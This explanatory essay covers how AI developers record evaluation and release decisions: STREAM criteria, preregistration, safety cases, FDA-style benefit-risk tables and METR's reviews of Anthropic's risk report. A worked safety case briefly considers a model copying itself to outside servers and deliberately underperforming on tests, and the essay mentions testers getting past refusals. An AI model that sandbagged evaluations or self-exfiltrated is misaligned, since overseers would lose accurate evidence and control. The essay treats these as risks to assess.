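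For a human baseline, the record should cover how many people took the test, what they were expert in, how the testers recruited them, how long they had, what tools they could use, and whether they had a reason to try hard. Tired or badly paid experts will set a low baseline and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A small group also makes any threshold based on the baseline uncertain. If ten experts averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval around the baseline runs from about 61% to 79%.

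### Choosing a setting after seeing the scores

Suppose the testers try a second setting, with a search tool and more time for each question, and the model answers 86 of 120 correctly, or 72%. Its score is above the threshold in this setting but below it in the first. Testers who choose a setting after seeing the results can reasonably argue for the first because it is closer to ordinary use, or for the second because it is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

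Some of the gain may be luck. If the second setting corrected 14 answers but made six previously correct answers wrong, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from just below zero to about 14 points. Comparing results question by question, as Anthropic recommends for comparing two models, is more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

Choosing a setting after seeing the scores biases the result even when both settings are equally good. A model that would get 75% of all such questions right under either setting is above the 70% threshold, but it will score below 70% on about 9% of single runs of 120 questions. If testers run both settings and report the lower score, the chance of a falsely reassuring result rises to about 17%. With five settings it is about 37%. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If testers use the same questions each time, the scores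 will be correlated and the chance will rise less steeply.

Reporting the higher score overstates ability instead. That is often the safer mistake, and the highest score matters because attackers will use whatever works best. But testers should decide in advance to report the highest score, and they should list every setting they tried. They can avoid most of the bias by choosing the setting on a separate batch of questions and using it once on the real test.

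The same thing can happen with versions of a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 describes running the same tests on many versions during training and using the results to guide further training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to this process, suspecting that Anthropic continued until most tests passed. If so, the released version was bound to pass most of them. A record should therefore state how many earlier versions the developer tested and whether the results influenced training. A test that nobody used during training would be better evidence.

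### The STREAM standard

STREAM turns most of these points into 28 criteria in six groups. Some criteria are alternatives, so a report on a test with human graders, for example, does not have to meet the criteria for automated graders.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and the route to harm that the test concerns; which scores would count as evidence for or against danger; a sample question and answer |
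| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions; origin of the answer key; the graders, their methods and how far they agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Versions tested; active safeguards and attempts to get past them; prompts, tools and limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Suitable summary scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human participants, their scores and their working conditions, or the reason for having none and another point of comparison |
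| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions and the evidence for them; what would have changed them; forecasts; time for review; disagreements |

A reader gives the report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for partial compliance and zero otherwise. For example, a report that gives a confidence interval gets half a point for uncertainty. To get the full point, it must also give the number of runs and put the figures in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. Five people tried a late draft of the criteria on two recent model reports, and McCaslin and colleagues then clarified the wording.

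A high score shows only that the reporting is good. A developer can get full marks with a poor test if the report has enough detail for readers to see that the test is poor.

The last group of criteria is the closest to a decision record. A report must link its conclusion to particular results and mention other important evidence, such as red-teaming. It must also state which results would have changed the conclusion, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether any would have. In an invented example from the paper, a developer tells government institutes in Britain and the United States beforehand that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is a score above the human expert average on two or more benchmarks.

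The criterion on forecasts requires an estimate of how much the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways of using it. For models that anyone can download, the forecast must also cover the next 12 to 24 months, because the developer cannot take back downloaded copies.

Another criterion covers how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. A rough number of days is enough for full marks. McCaslin and colleagues say that teams had only a few hours or days on some past releases, and a reader who sees a confident conclusion will probably assume they had longer. The final criterion covers whether any notable uncertainties or disagreements arose that could have affected the conclusion.

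McCaslin and colleagues called this version 1 of STREAM and planned to update it. It covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, but they thought it would be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) compares its own broader system with earlier reporting frameworks, including STREAM, and criticizes most such frameworks for remaining proposals.

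### What public results leave out

Reuel and colleagues built a tool that gathers published results from many sources and checks what information comes with them. They based its fields on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

It traces each score to the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule used to produce it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH refers to the advanced section of a version called MATH-500.

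For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published data lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside group had reported the same kind of result, the outside group supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developer never did. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields the tool checks for.

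Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in setup could explain many of those gaps, but readers cannot check this without the settings.

These figures mostly concern general benchmarks, not tests for severe risks. The tool also relies on shared databases and automatic extraction, so some missing details may be in company logs or in documents it did not capture. The figures are good evidence of what an ordinary reader can find, but weaker evidence of what developers wrote down.

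### Preregistration

Even with better reports, testers could still choose a convenient reading of the results. To guard against this, they can preregister a test, which means writing down the plan and how they will interpret each possible outcome before running it, then publishing the plan or filing it with someone else. Many researchers in other fields adopted preregistration after too many published findings failed to hold up when others repeated the experiments. STREAM gives full marks for falsifying conditions only if the report also states whether the developer registered its interpretations in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

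The plan for the invented test could fit in a paragraph. The testers will run these 120 questions on the release version of the model, once in each setting. They will count refusals as correct. The higher score will count, and the developer will treat the model as having reached the threshold if the upper end of the 95% interval is 70% or more. Under this plan, a score of 86 means the model has reached the threshold, and nobody can decide later that only the first setting was realistic.

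Testers sometimes have good reason to depart from a plan. Once OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra had memorized some of the flaws in ExploitBench, a registered plan would not have been a good reason to keep the original test. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to change its interpretation after registering it, as long as the report acknowledges the change. The record should then include both versions and explain what the testers had seen when they made the change.

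Preregistration also doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. A plan that stays private, like OpenAI's persuasion thresholds for GPT-4o, is of little use to outsiders.

### Details that could help an attacker

Some of this disclosure would help people misuse models. A question about modifying a virus may contain part of the answer, and a full account of how testers got past a safeguard would show others how to do it. ISED Canada recommends openness by default but would withhold dangerous datasets and methods of attack from the public. It would also withhold a large share of ordinary test questions, because developers might otherwise train later models on them. Governments, other trusted bodies and the model's developer could see more.

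STREAM uses third-party attestation to handle sensitive details. The developer leaves them out of the public report but gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. In the report, the developer confirms that it did this and includes a statement from that body about what it saw. The developer then loses no marks for the omission. It can still publish a good deal, including a sample question with the name of the virus blacked out.

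In the invented case, the developer might withhold the 120 questions and the prompts that defeated the model's refusals. In a useful attestation, the institute would state that it had read the questions, considered them relevant to the threat, confirmed the score of 86 from the logs, and found the effort to get past refusals adequate. If the institute said only that it had "reviewed the evaluation", readers would not know whether it had done any of these things.

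Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for letting outside evaluators see confidential material. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of it could help malicious actors, so it gives outside groups deep access and has them share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also withholds commercially sensitive information, such as details of its computing and training. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for secrecy than the danger of misuse, so a record should state which reason applies to each omission.

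## Writing down the judgement, the trade-offs and the dissent

Even a well-reported test is rarely enough to decide whether a developer should release a model. Results can conflict, and someone has to weigh them alongside the benefits of release and the drawbacks of waiting. The people who do this often disagree. Engineers in dangerous industries record such judgements in safety cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a table of benefits and risks, and for the drugs it approves, it also publishes its reviewers' arguments.

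### The parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed after a series of accidents, when critics argued that a company could obey every design rule without thinking through how its own system might fail.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and the setting in which people will use it. The objective defines what counts as safe enough, which in the paper's example is less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The evidence includes test results, expert opinions and red-teaming reports. The argument explains why this evidence shows that the system meets the objective. Readers should treat the system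 as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

Ordinary test reports usually don't include an argument for why the results show that a model is safe enough. A developer may report that a model scored below a capability threshold, but in a safety case the developer also has to explain why models below that threshold are safe enough. The developer should also address defeaters, which are objections that would make the argument fail if true.

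### A small safety case for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to registered customers for six months through an interface it controls. The developer claims that during this time the model will be unable to set up a working copy of itself on outside computers without human help.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument and breaks it into five subclaims. The table applies them to the example, using invented evidence.

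| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A model that fails the test tasks could not copy itself | Testers found three ways to do it, and all require the model to rent a server and move a very large file; 12 tasks cover these steps | There is a fourth way that needs no rented server |
| The model fails the tasks even after training on them | After training on 300 human demonstrations, it completed two of the 12 | The model deliberately performs badly |
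| That training would have brought out the ability | The same method revived a skill that the developer had hidden in another copy | The model could do the tasks by a method that the demonstrations do not show |
| The model will stay unable for six months | The developer keeps the model on its own servers and repeats the tests monthly | Customers connect it to new software that makes it more capable between tests |
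| The testers are about as resourceful as customers and the model | Six specialists worked for four weeks, and an outside team found nothing new | Thousands of customers find something that six specialists missed |

The result that looks most convincing, two tasks out of 12, proves little without the first and third subclaims. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published sketch of a safety case for a similar gap, because it gave evidence for the claim that a model posed no new risk of cyberattack but no argument connecting the two.

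Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers can also give each subclaim a probability and combine them. If reviewers are 95% sure of each subclaim in the example, and the subclaims are independent, they should be about 77% sure that all five hold. Even if the subclaims aren't independent, the figure must lie between 75% and 95%. To be 99.9% sure of the whole argument, reviewers would need to be about 99.98% sure of each independent subclaim, and few people would be that sure of any row in the table.

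If a subclaim were false, this argument would no longer show that the model can't copy itself, but that wouldn't mean the model will. The developer could add a second argument, for example that its monitoring would catch an attempt in time. It should also write down when the case expires, which here could be after six months, or sooner if the model completes four of the 12 tasks in a monthly test.

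### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that safety cases for AI leave out much of the practice that the name refers to. They mainly object that AI researchers tend to write about safety cases as something a developer produces when a model is finished and ready for release. In aviation, engineers start the safety argument during design and maintain it until the aircraft retires. They call an aircraft safe because of the choices they made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

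The small case above has this weakness, because it doesn't record whether the developer could have trained the model to be worse at the dangerous tasks. For biological weapons, the equivalent choice might be to remove certain papers from the training data. Feakins and colleagues propose that developers log hazards from the start and record what they did about each. A "risk owner" would then accept the residual risk or pay for more protection. Under British practice, the owner can stop when reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

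Without this work, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves what a company has already decided to do. Buhl and colleagues report a similar criticism from other engineers, who say safety cases give false assurance because they are very hard to write or review properly.

The complaint about timing applies well to Clymer and colleagues, who deliberately focus on release decisions, but less well to Buhl and colleagues, who mention that some industries begin safety cases before development. AI developers have less control over what they make than aircraft engineers do. They discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it, so they will probably have to rely more heavily on tests. But they can still record the choices they made in training, and the York proposal is convincing on that point. Its worked example is a sketch supported by published research,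 so it doesn't show how well the fuller approach would work inside a company.

### Writing the opposing case

The developer usually writes the safety case, and it wants the system to be approved. Reviewers can check the contents of the case and still miss a danger that the developer left out. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that independent experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. The two sides would respond to each other, ideally several times and in person, before anyone decided. Regulators could fund the experts so that they had resources comparable to the developer's.

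The idea comes partly from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This is a fair correction of the history but a weaker objection to the AI proposal, because a ministry can refuse to give up safety cases and still benefit from a second document setting out the arguments against them.

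In the small example, a risk case might describe a customer who gives the model access to the company's cloud account. The model starts a new server there, so it doesn't have to rent one. This scenario would defeat the first subclaim, and it is more useful to a decision-maker than a general warning that the tests may be incomplete. The developer could respond by adding a task or by forbidding that kind of access.

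### How the FDA separates evidence from conclusions

Safety cases are usually about whether risk is low enough. They are less helpful when a developer has to weigh that risk against the good a model could do. The FDA weighs risks against benefits for every new drug, because all drugs can cause harm and it considers a drug safe only if the benefits outweigh the risks.

The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes a table that the agency's reviewers fill in. Its rows cover the disease, the existing treatments, the benefits of the drug, and its risks and how to manage them. Each row has one column for evidence and uncertainties and another for conclusions and reasons. A final part brings the rows together in an overall judgement. The FDA's drug centre has included the table in its review templates since 2015.

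The two columns make it easier to see whether readers disagree about the evidence or about whether the conclusion follows from it. The first two rows affect how much uncertainty is acceptable. The FDA will tolerate more uncertainty about a drug for a serious disease with no good treatment than about one for a mild condition that other drugs already treat.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Aduhelm, shows how much an outsider can learn from such a file. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials after an early analysis suggested they would fail. Later results from one trial showed that patients on the high dose declined 22% less than patients on a placebo, but the other trial, which had an identical design, showed no such benefit. In November 2020, none of the FDA's 11 outside advisers recommended approval.

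The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval on 7 June 2021. This route lets the agency approve a drug based on an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. In this case, the effect was the removal of amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain.

FDA (2021) explained its reasons in a summary memo that gives both sides of the internal argument. The clinical reviewer, Dr Krudys, found the successful trial exceptionally persuasive and thought the evidence could support standard approval. The clinical pharmacology team also recommended approval, partly because its simulations suggested that the good result was very unlikely to be due to chance. The statistical reviewer, Dr Massie, recommended against approval. Massie argued that analyses devised after the trials could not make up for a failed trial, and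 that the successful trial might have succeeded because patients on the placebo got worse late in the study.

The memo also lists what the reviewers agreed on. All three reviews treated the second trial as negative and accepted that it created real uncertainty. This shows the reader that the dispute was about how far the other evidence could make up for it.

Senior officials also answered the objections in writing. Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reports that Peter Stein, who directed the Office of New Drugs, explained why he rejected Massie's argument about the placebo patients. BioPharma Dive reported that Stein also conceded that the clinical evidence was "short of what we would require for standard approval". Becker's Hospital Review's *Aduhelm's journey to approval was riddled with objections* names another opponent, Sylva Collins,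 who headed the biostatistics office.

The agency posted the senior officials' memos first and the full statistical review about a week later, according to the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2021). During that week, readers knew the statisticians' objections mainly through a summary by officials who had overruled them. But the complete reviews contained enough detail for Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues to re-examine the main disagreements two years later in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*.

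### What the file left out

An 18-month congressional investigation found much that the published reviews did not reveal. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, but the true total is unknown. For 66 of the calls and email exchanges, investigators found no official record beyond scheduling emails. Biogen, not the FDA, kept the notes of the joint working group's meetings.

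The statisticians also had less chance to influence the outcome than their colleagues. They stopped receiving invitations to the working group in about October 2019, after they raised concerns. Before the advisers met, other FDA staff spent at least a month drafting a joint briefing document with Biogen, while the statisticians had two or three days to comment on it. The FDA's internal review later concluded that the document favoured approval and that a joint document was inappropriate when the agency's staff disagreed so much.

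In one dispute, the head of the neuroscience office recalled meeting the statisticians' leadership to try to resolve the disagreement, but the director of the statistics division didn't recall any such meeting. A dated two-line note would have settled whether it took place.

The dissent field in a decision record should include the objection, when the objectors saw the evidence, how long they had to review it, which meetings they attended, and who answered them. The objectors should write the objection themselves. Massie's own review was far more useful to outsiders than the joint briefing document, in which other people decided how much space to give the statisticians' doubts.

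### The same table for an AI release

Suppose a developer has a model that finds and repairs security flaws in companies' software. Criminals could also use it to attack those companies. A better monitor for misuse will be ready in three months. The developer can release the model to everyone now, wait for the monitor, or admit only vetted customers until the monitor is ready. The options are the same after that, so the table covers only the first three months. The figures are invented, and "break-ins" means serious ones.

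| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **The problem** | Potential customers suffer about 200 break-ins a month; many go unreported | Serious, and slow repair of known flaws is a major cause |
| **Existing tools** | Repairs take 20 days with current tools and took eight with the model in a trial at 50 companies | Current tools leave a large gap |
| **Benefit** | General release would prevent about 30 break-ins a month, and vetted release about 18; the trial companies had unusually good security staff | Worth having now, though the trial may exaggerate it |
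| **Residual risk and safeguards** | Misuse would cause about 12 break-ins a month under general release (range 4 to 40) and about one under vetted release (range 0 to 3). The chance of a very large attack within three months is 0.3% or 0.03% | Most of the risk comes from unknown customers, and vetting removes most of it |
| **Overall** | Net break-ins prevented in three months: 54 with general release, 51 with vetted release, none with waiting | Release to vetted customers now and to everyone when the monitor is ready |

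Waiting would allow 51 break-ins that vetted release would prevent, so the developer has to record its reasons for any delay as well as any release. Vetted release and general release are almost equal on the central estimates. General release would prevent three more ordinary break-ins than vetted release but add 0.27 percentage points to the chance of a very large attack. If the developer considers one very large attack worse than about 1,100 ordinary break-ins (3 ÷ 0.0027), it should prefer vetted release.

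No test can supply that number. It is a judgement about how much worse a disaster is than many smaller harms, and without the calculation the developer might not notice that it had made one. The ranges point the same way. If misuse were at the top of its range, general release would cause a net 30 break-ins, while vetted release would still prevent 45. (Both figures keep the central estimate of the benefit.)

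These numbers can look more certain than they are. The FDA's framework is qualitative, and a developer with no basis for an estimate should say so in the table and explain its reasoning in words. Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. A patient who may benefit from a drug usually faces its side effects too, but the security model protects customers while strangers may suffer the attacks. For controlled drugs such as opioids, the FDA also considers harm to people who were never meant to take them. An AI developer should likewise list who benefits and who is exposed to the risk.

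### Who signs and who objects

Somebody has to be responsible for a judgement like the one about 1,100 break-ins. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra's biology rating attributes the rating only to "we". In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) proposed in October that every consequential decision about advanced AI should have a named owner. They want the owner to be a person because responsibility tends to get lost in a committee.

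Under the proposal, staff write the record before they act on the decision. They record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Later, they add what happened. The rule also covers earlier choices that shape a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

The challenger should be someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on approval. An independent supervisor would see the full record, including the challengers' names. If the owner overrode a warning, the full record would attribute that decision to them by name. The public would get a summary with the owner's name and whether anyone had objected. Under the proposal, companies would also publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. That number is hard to interpret alone, since a company with few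 changes may have made good decisions or ignored good objections.

The FDA did the reverse with aducanumab and published the objectors' names. Outsiders could see that the head of biostatistics was among them, which made the dissent harder to dismiss. But a junior employee at an AI company may have more to lose than a senior civil servant. A reasonable compromise is to include the objector's role and arguments in the public record, and the name only in the internal record. This won't protect everyone, because in a team of five the role may identify the person.

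Rosenbacke and colleagues support their ideas with fifty older practices, from the football referee to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. These are examples of people finding such rules useful, but they don't test whether the rules would work at an AI company. The researchers acknowledge that their theory doesn't establish this either. Three of the four also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

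### Whether the person who signs understands the case

A named owner is of limited value if that person hasn't understood what they signed. This risk is growing because AI can now write a long, polished safety case that no human has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that the decision-maker write a "Personal Understanding Statement" claiming that they understand enough to make this particular decision, and support that claim with evidence.

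The statement covers the argument for safety, the system and its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be making at all. For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to:

- follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion;
- explain it in their own words;
- predict what would happen to it if something changed;
- challenge it with plausible objections;
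- revise it when it no longer supports the decision.

In one suggested test, the decision-maker has to defend the case without AI help. In another, they have to find the logical flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

No chief executive will understand every detail, so the method allows them to rely on experts if they explain why that trust is justified. They also list what they do not understand and record whether the decision depends on each item. For example, an executive who doesn't know how a test works may need only its result. If the decision depends on an assumption that the executive can't assess, they should resolve the problem, justify relying on someone else, or not decide.

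Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks with a team of four, supported by a research leader and the method's developer. The team imagined a robotics company that wanted to use an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. It first examined a published safety case from Google DeepMind, but that case covered use inside Google and harms the team took to be above $1 billion, while the imaginary company cared about losses above $10 million and injuries to workers. The team eventually replaced the decision about whether to use the agent with one about whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence first.

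The exercise therefore helped people find gaps, including some in their own understanding. The team also designed the tests for decision-makers, but nobody took them, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass make better decisions than people who fail.

### Three objections to written reasons

Critics can object that people decide first and think of reasons later. The aducanumab case gives some support to this objection. In November 2020 Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, told the advisers that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", as RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported. The FDA's approval seven months later depended on amyloid. According to the congressional report, an internal council responded unfavourably to standard approval on 7 April 2021, and on 28 April the FDA told Biogen that it was considering the accelerated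 route.

Officials may have wanted to approve the drug and looked for another way to do it. They may also have sincerely changed their minds, because accelerated approval had been on a list of options since June 2019. The record can't prove either explanation, but readers can ask which is right only because Dunn's earlier statement was public. An AI developer can preserve the same kind of evidence by dating each draft of its reasons and keeping the old ones. Barrett and colleagues also suggest looking for signs that a case is too neat, such as missing awkward facts or toned-down expert objections.

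Reasons invented after a decision can still be good ones, and a reader can check them against the evidence. They do more damage when others treat the decision as a precedent, because later teams will follow a rule that nobody applied in the original decision.

Another objection is that people who fear a lawsuit will write less. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly agree, warning that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging the owner on whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings, and not punishing a reasonable decision that turned out badly. A company can adopt that rule for its own staff, but courts don't have to follow it.

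The 66 undocumented exchanges about aducanumab are poor evidence that liability keeps people from writing things down. The FDA's handbook told staff to record "substantive" calls but didn't define the word, which could explain the gaps just as well. A clear rule about what to record would be an easy first step whichever explanation is right.

Recording also takes time. If a developer makes 150 evaluation decisions before a release and each short record takes 20 minutes, the total is 50 hours. A large company can spare that time, though much of the work may fall on a few senior people in the last days before release. Full safety cases and tests of understanding take far longer. Barrett and colleagues needed 12 weeks for one imaginary decision and still left out some of the analysis. It makes sense to save those methods for decisions that could cause severe harm or that the developer can't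 reverse. For routine contacts, the FDA's internal review suggested that a bulleted email summary might be enough.

### Whether giving reasons improves decisions

Buhl and colleagues found little direct evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Such evidence is hard to get because serious accidents are rare and nobody can run the same power station both with and without a safety case.

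*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychology experiments on how having to explain a judgement affects people's thinking, and finds that the effect depends heavily on the circumstances. People think more carefully and self-critically if they know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about how they reached the decision and not just how it turned out. People who have already committed to a choice tend to use the explanation to defend it.

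Giving reasons can make a judgement worse. In a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students rated strawberry jams. Those who first had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who only gave ratings. Judging a safety case is very different from rating jam, because the evidence is mostly explicit and other people have to check the reasoning. Still, the experiment suggests that experienced testers shouldn't be forced to replace a vague worry with a tidier reason. The record should allow an entry such as "the transcripts look wrong and I can't yet say why", with a date by which someone will investigate.

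## Having outsiders check the record

The people who write a decision record are badly placed to notice its flaws. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had an unusually thorough outside check. METR reviewed two sections of the report on very different terms, and in one of them it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed a threshold.

### The finding on automated research

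The finding applies the threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic had reworded a week before the report's cut-off date of 15 July. Models can cross it by being able to replace the company's research staff or by dramatically accelerating progress, and the dispute was about acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, breaks that part into two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The gain must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

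METR calls this an early warning threshold. A company can cross it while the risk of a catastrophe is still low.

*AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the risk report, describes Anthropic's evidence, which covered how close its models were to being able to do its researchers' work and showed that their capabilities were growing at an increasing rate. The post also notes that Anthropic presented this part of its case less formally than the part on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes. The misalignment section has eight numbered claims, so a critic can say which one fails.

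According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic concluded in its public report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company still considered the risk of the most serious harms low, though higher than in its previous report.

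### Where METR disagreed

In its review, published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR had read a private version of the risk report, which was less confident. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative summary than "less than two".

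METR was working from Anthropic's own numbers, so the data explain little of the disagreement. The wording explains more, because it puts the line at two and the estimate was 1.97. Somebody has to decide how certain they must be that the line has been crossed, as they would with a test score just under its threshold.

METR's later analysis put the acceleration for October at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the figure of 1.97 had the same proportional uncertainty, the chance that the true value was above two would be a little under half. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but hardly enough to make a value above two implausible. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible best guess, but the public version left out the doubt about it. The largest difference was between two versions of Anthropic's own report.

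Choosing the baseline still takes some judgement. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and someone has to decide when that was. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was. METR's figure of 1.9 therefore doesn't show by itself that the company had crossed its threshold, although Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it had.

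Anthropic's position moved the same way in November. Cotra quotes the company as saying in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Zinner describes a disclosure that the company had met the threshold, based on expected models.

### What METR could check and what readers could

Alongside the review, METR published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for more than eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

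One useful item was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe.

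METR could not check everything. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without asking to try the unreleased models. The cause of the acceleration was especially hard to determine. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause with some confidence and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share. Most of the METR team thought the pace was about double, but the team said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

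Readers outside the company could check much less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can mainly examine the analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The confidence interval in that analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The analysis is fragile, because the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed other assumptions, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

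Outsiders can still use the published figures to make their own estimates. Cotra used them to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress depends on both better algorithms and computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten times because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times on average. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the polls were emoji votes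 on Slack and Cotra's model is very simple.

An earlier review shows that outsiders can catch errors by reading the record closely. In May, METR (2026) examined the same section of Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had broader doubts about the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can still see the original problems.

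### The terms of the two reviews

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the misalignment section of the August report. The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight". The table compares the terms of this review with those of the November review.

| | October: misalignment | November: automated research |
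|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | A private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data |
| **Control over publication** | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR kept control of its methods and conclusions |
| **Redactions** | None | In the accompanying study, most of the evidence METR found most informative |
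| **Disclosure** | METR stated that Anthropic had made none, and that its own conclusions had not changed | METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |

The October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, was published without redactions, whereas Anthropic heavily redacted a review in which METR had more freedom. The October reviewers had seen only one document, so they had little confidential information to reveal. Readers can tell little about an evaluator's independence from the number of redactions unless they also know how much the evaluator saw.

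The harm from a veto is hidden, because readers never learn of a review that a company has blocked. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used its veto to influence METR in October, but an evaluator who knows about a veto may soften a criticism without being asked. The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets readers know that something is missing and whether it matters.

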